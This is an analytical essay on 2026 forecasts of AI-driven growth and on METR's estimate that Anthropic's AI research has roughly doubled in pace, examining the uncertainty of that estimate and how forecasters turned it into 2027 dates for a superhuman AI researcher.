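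A 2026 study by Federal Reserve economist Ezra Karger and colleagues separated forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of economic growth. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports the results. The study gave 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 AI specialists (27 in industry and 25 in policy) the same descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Participants gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast economic growth under it.

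The groups gave fairly similar probabilities to the three scenarios, although the AI experts and the public leaned somewhat towards rapid progress and the superforecasters towards slow progress. For slow progress, all the groups predicted essentially no acceleration in growth. For moderate progress, they predicted an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of annual growth. For rapid progress, approaching AGI, they predicted substantial gains, but only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4 percent a year.

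Most participants therefore didn't predict anything close to explosive growth, even when they had to assume rapid progress, so doubts about capability can't fully explain their caution. The AI specialists may have given higher forecasts because they have a commercial interest, as Klement suspects, or because they know more about what such systems could do. Forecasts for the rapid scenario also varied widely within each group, perhaps because participants interpreted its description differently.

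The forecasts are less informative about what happens after 2030. In the example where AI takes over 1 percent of tasks a year, growth is only 4 percent when half the work is automated. An economist who thinks the last tasks will be automated by 2060 and one who thinks they never will be could both forecast 4 percent growth for 2030.

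## One measurement and several forecasts: the November 2026 report on Anthropic

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth will take years to check. The speed-up of AI research is easier to observe if a company shares its records, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave access to many of its records to METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. METR's staff worked with the data for 11 weeks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, most of them judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), able to do all AI research, would probably arrive in 2027, and cited METR's estimate as the biggest single reason.

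### What METR measured

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

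Those models affect both the size of the estimate and how to interpret it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic reported earlier because it includes newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with the same pace before and after. The internal models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. A single jump would bring every later milestone forward by the same few months, while a lasting change would bring each successive milestone forward by more.

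The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one of the more sceptical commentaries, notes that the interval leaves out the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give anything from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

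The estimate is a ratio, so an unusually slow earlier period would also inflate it. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace was really 13 points a year, the acceleration is 1.5-fold. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate might be too high, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. The estimate might be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently, and because the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

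METR's overall estimate of about 2 is therefore a judgement based on the index, interviews and unpublished data. Team members disagreed, and a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that the change did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training computation, though computing power was still growing. That left AI assistance, hiring, new data and research breakthroughs as possible causes. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa, and the staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

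METR's best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring or a breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not account for how long it has lasted. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) That argument has some force, but less for a company that keeps hiring.

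Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

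METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found none that seemed likely to stop progress within 12 months. This is direct but weak evidence in the dispute over whether a fixed supply of experiments would stop a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic's supply of computing power was still growing and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

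### Why twelvefold productivity can mean twofold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji to vote on how much the best internal model helped them. The average answer was about 12-fold in October, twice what it had been for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Both figures are compatible with a twofold pace of progress, because they measure perceived help and code output, not the pace of progress.

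Code output measures what engineers produce, while uplift measures how much AI assistance is worth to them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a precise version of uplift called serial labour acceleration. A fourfold acceleration means the company would be equally happy with its present AI tools or with no AI and employees who do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The pace of progress is how quickly the models improve, which also depends on computing power and how hard further improvements are to find.

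In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated uplift from code output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before and that AI helped only with coding. Under those assumptions, every standard economic model he tried gave an uplift above 2.

The Cobb-Douglas version is short enough to do by hand. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, so that

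research work = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

In this model they go on spending half their time on code however fast it becomes. Other work stays the same, code rises eightfold, and the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.8. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers instead move most of their time to the other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend more time on code. Applying the constant-elasticity function with equal weights to the same starting point gives:

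| Elasticity between code and other work | Share of time spent coding after an eightfold rise | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from 4 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 percent | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50 percent | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 83 percent | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The uplift depends more on the amount of useful code and the share of time that researchers used to spend coding than on the elasticity. The elasticity hardly matters here, although it was a major difficulty in the models of research and growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. If researchers used to spend a quarter of their time coding instead of half, the Cobb-Douglas uplift from eight times the code is only 1.7.

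Getting from uplift to the pace of progress takes a model of research. In the eight-parameter model that Kwa had published in February, labour has an exponent of about 0.21, and software accounts for about 63 percent of the growth in effective compute. Those values give:

| Uplift of all research labour | Speed of software progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.2 times | 1.15 times |
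| 12 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 36 times | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |

Even if the Slack polls were accurate, this model would predict a pace of 1.4. To reach 1.7, roughly the pace METR's estimates imply, AI would have to make researchers 36 times as productive. If METR is right, labour probably matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI also makes better use of the computers. Raising the exponent on labour from 0.21 to 0.3 would be enough to reconcile a real 12-fold increase in productivity with a pace of 1.7.

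The polls are a poor basis for choosing between these explanations. METR treated them as very loose evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in giving calibrated answers. Respondents may also confuse speed with value. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in its own survey that month. Making a chart in five minutes instead of an hour is a 12-fold gain in speed, but the chart may be worth very little if nobody would have bothered to make it without AI.

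### From a factor of 2 to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues wanted only the part of the acceleration that comes from AI, since that is what their model calculates, and they put it at 1.7. Attributing 80 percent of the increase in the index to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, and splitting METR's twofold estimate on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8 = 1.74. If AI's share stays at 80 percent, METR's plausible range becomes about 1.2 to 2.6.

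The forecasters had last run their model less than three months earlier. Even under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, it gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. He had also given even odds of a SAR before 2029. With the model so far out, they forecast the SAR again by several methods:

| Method | SAR arrives | What it holds constant |
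|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 | The model's equations and parameter ranges |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration |
| Research uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The rate at which that gain is growing |
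| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The recent trend, with no speed-up from automation |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 | The assumption that software alone can sustain an explosion |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Its exponential growth rate |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertain parameters. The earlier date for uplift per point assumes there was no meaningful automation a year before, so all the speed-up is recent. The later date assumes employees' reports are accurate.

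The most elaborate method gives the earliest date because the runs that survive its filter tend to be ones in which AI already has unusually good research taste. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. These runs also let automation keep accelerating progress, which the simple trend in research taste does not. When the forecasters also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the SAR came later because progress in the surviving runs had been speeding up less steeply.

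Filtering on a pace of 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose, for example, that 4 percent of a model's runs have a pace of 1.7, the other 96 percent have a pace of 1.2, and METR's evidence is five times as likely if the pace is 1.7 as if it is 1.2. The fast runs should then get a weight of about 17 percent, but filtering gives them 100 percent. The evidence would have to be 24 times as likely under the faster pace to make the two equally probable.

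The forecasters could answer that they should no longer take the starting odds from a model that gave such a low probability to what happened. That is reasonable, and it is a good argument for relying on the simpler methods, which give later dates. Those methods start from the recent pace, so they depend less on the old odds, but their dates would still be too early if that pace were overestimated.

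How the pace changes next is uncertain too. With 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, a forecaster can continue the series in several ways:

| Assumption after November 2026 | AI-driven pace in November 2027 | Progress in that year, in years at the historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays at 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| It rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| It is multiplied by 1.42 every six months | 3.4 | 2.5 |
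| Its excess over 1 is multiplied by 3.5 every six months | 9.6 | 4.1 |

The first three differ by less than a year's worth of progress, so the remaining distance matters more than the exact curve for a milestone as close as the forecasters think the SAR is. But the takeoff that follows would start very differently at a pace of 1.7 than at a pace of 9.6.

### Why the model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone.

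In the model, such AI has little influence because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. But according to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that some ideas had gone untested when coding each one took a day or more, and that the team now tests many more with AI's help. If coding time limited experiments more than computing power did, help with coding would speed up research more than the model allows. A single interview can't establish that for the whole company, but forecasters could test it by counting experiments.

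The other possibility is that the model was roughly right and the estimate of 1.7 is too high. The public evidence can't rule out the bottom of METR's range, where the AI-driven pace would be about 1.2, the same as the forecasters' figure for May.

### Reactions to the estimate

The exact size of the acceleration matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says those models could plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

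Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). She did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the line, which requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 model had no such feedback and could not have produced this result at any setting.

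Her reading depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in that period, the same data could show a doubling by METR's comparison but not by the policy's.

Mowshowitz found the acceleration unsurprising and criticised others, including METR's own staff, for not expecting it. He wrote that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear and that the companies could stop. Lifland and colleagues exclude the last possibility from their forecasts by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They first adopted that assumption in August, and it became harder to ignore in September, when Anthropic's chief executive called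 for slower development.

The choice of index is another reason for caution. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's gave different pictures in Todd's earlier look at the trend, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which AI works through many steps by itself, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. He thought the coding tasks mattered more for starting a feedback loop. But AI companies also have the most reason to train their models on those tasks, so Anthropic's index could rise faster than the broader ability to do research.

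### Eighteen months of *AI 2027*

Before METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project had graded the predictions in its April 2025 story and found events moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. By its new estimate, AI-driven research acceleration is five months ahead of the story. The two results are compatible because the grade covers many predictions and the new comparison covers only one. But the rest of the story depends on research acceleration, so an error in that prediction matters more than an error in most of the others.

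The timelines model published with the story originally used a mistaken formula for how much AI speeds up research, which the forecasters later corrected. With Lifland's central settings and steady doubling, running the model forward from March 2025 to November 2026 gives an overall pace of 1.6 with the mistaken formula and 1.2 with the corrected one. The new estimate of 1.7 is closer to the mistaken formula's result.

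Even so, the formula is still not credible, because it gave absurd values for earlier years. If METR's central estimate is right, the corrected version doesn't fit at this date because it makes the early speed-up grow too slowly, but it roughly fits if the true value is near the bottom of METR's range. This one measurement is too uncertain to show which of the two curves is better.

Time horizons have the same limitation. The original model started from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Eighteen months later, METR's old trend of doubling every seven months would give 1.5 hours, steady doubling every 4.5 months would give 4 hours, and the curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last would give about 7 hours. Good measurements could distinguish 1.5 hours from the other two, but distinguishing 4 hours from 7 is much harder when METR's interval for a single leading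 model, Claude Opus 4.6, spanned a factor of 12.

Forecasts of the next few months are easier to test. If METR's central estimate is right, the August model's forecast of the pace in November was wrong. The forecasters changed their predictions more after this apparent error than they had in the summer after adding two new kinds of evidence. In the summer, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for the Automated Coder were 26 months apart. By November, both expected the SAR, a later milestone, in 2027. They converged because they both accepted METR's estimate, so their agreement is not further evidence for it.

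Lifland's dates are now close to where they started. The first method in the April 2025 model put the superhuman coder in August 2027, and later corrections and a new model moved his dates for automated coding into the early 2030s. His return to 2027 is based on a measurement that did not exist when he made the first forecast, and on trends that run for about a year instead of a decade. If no SAR exists by the end of 2027, the date will have been wrong, but forecasters will still have to work out whether the error was in METR's factor of 2, the 80 percent attributed to AI, or the extrapolation from them.
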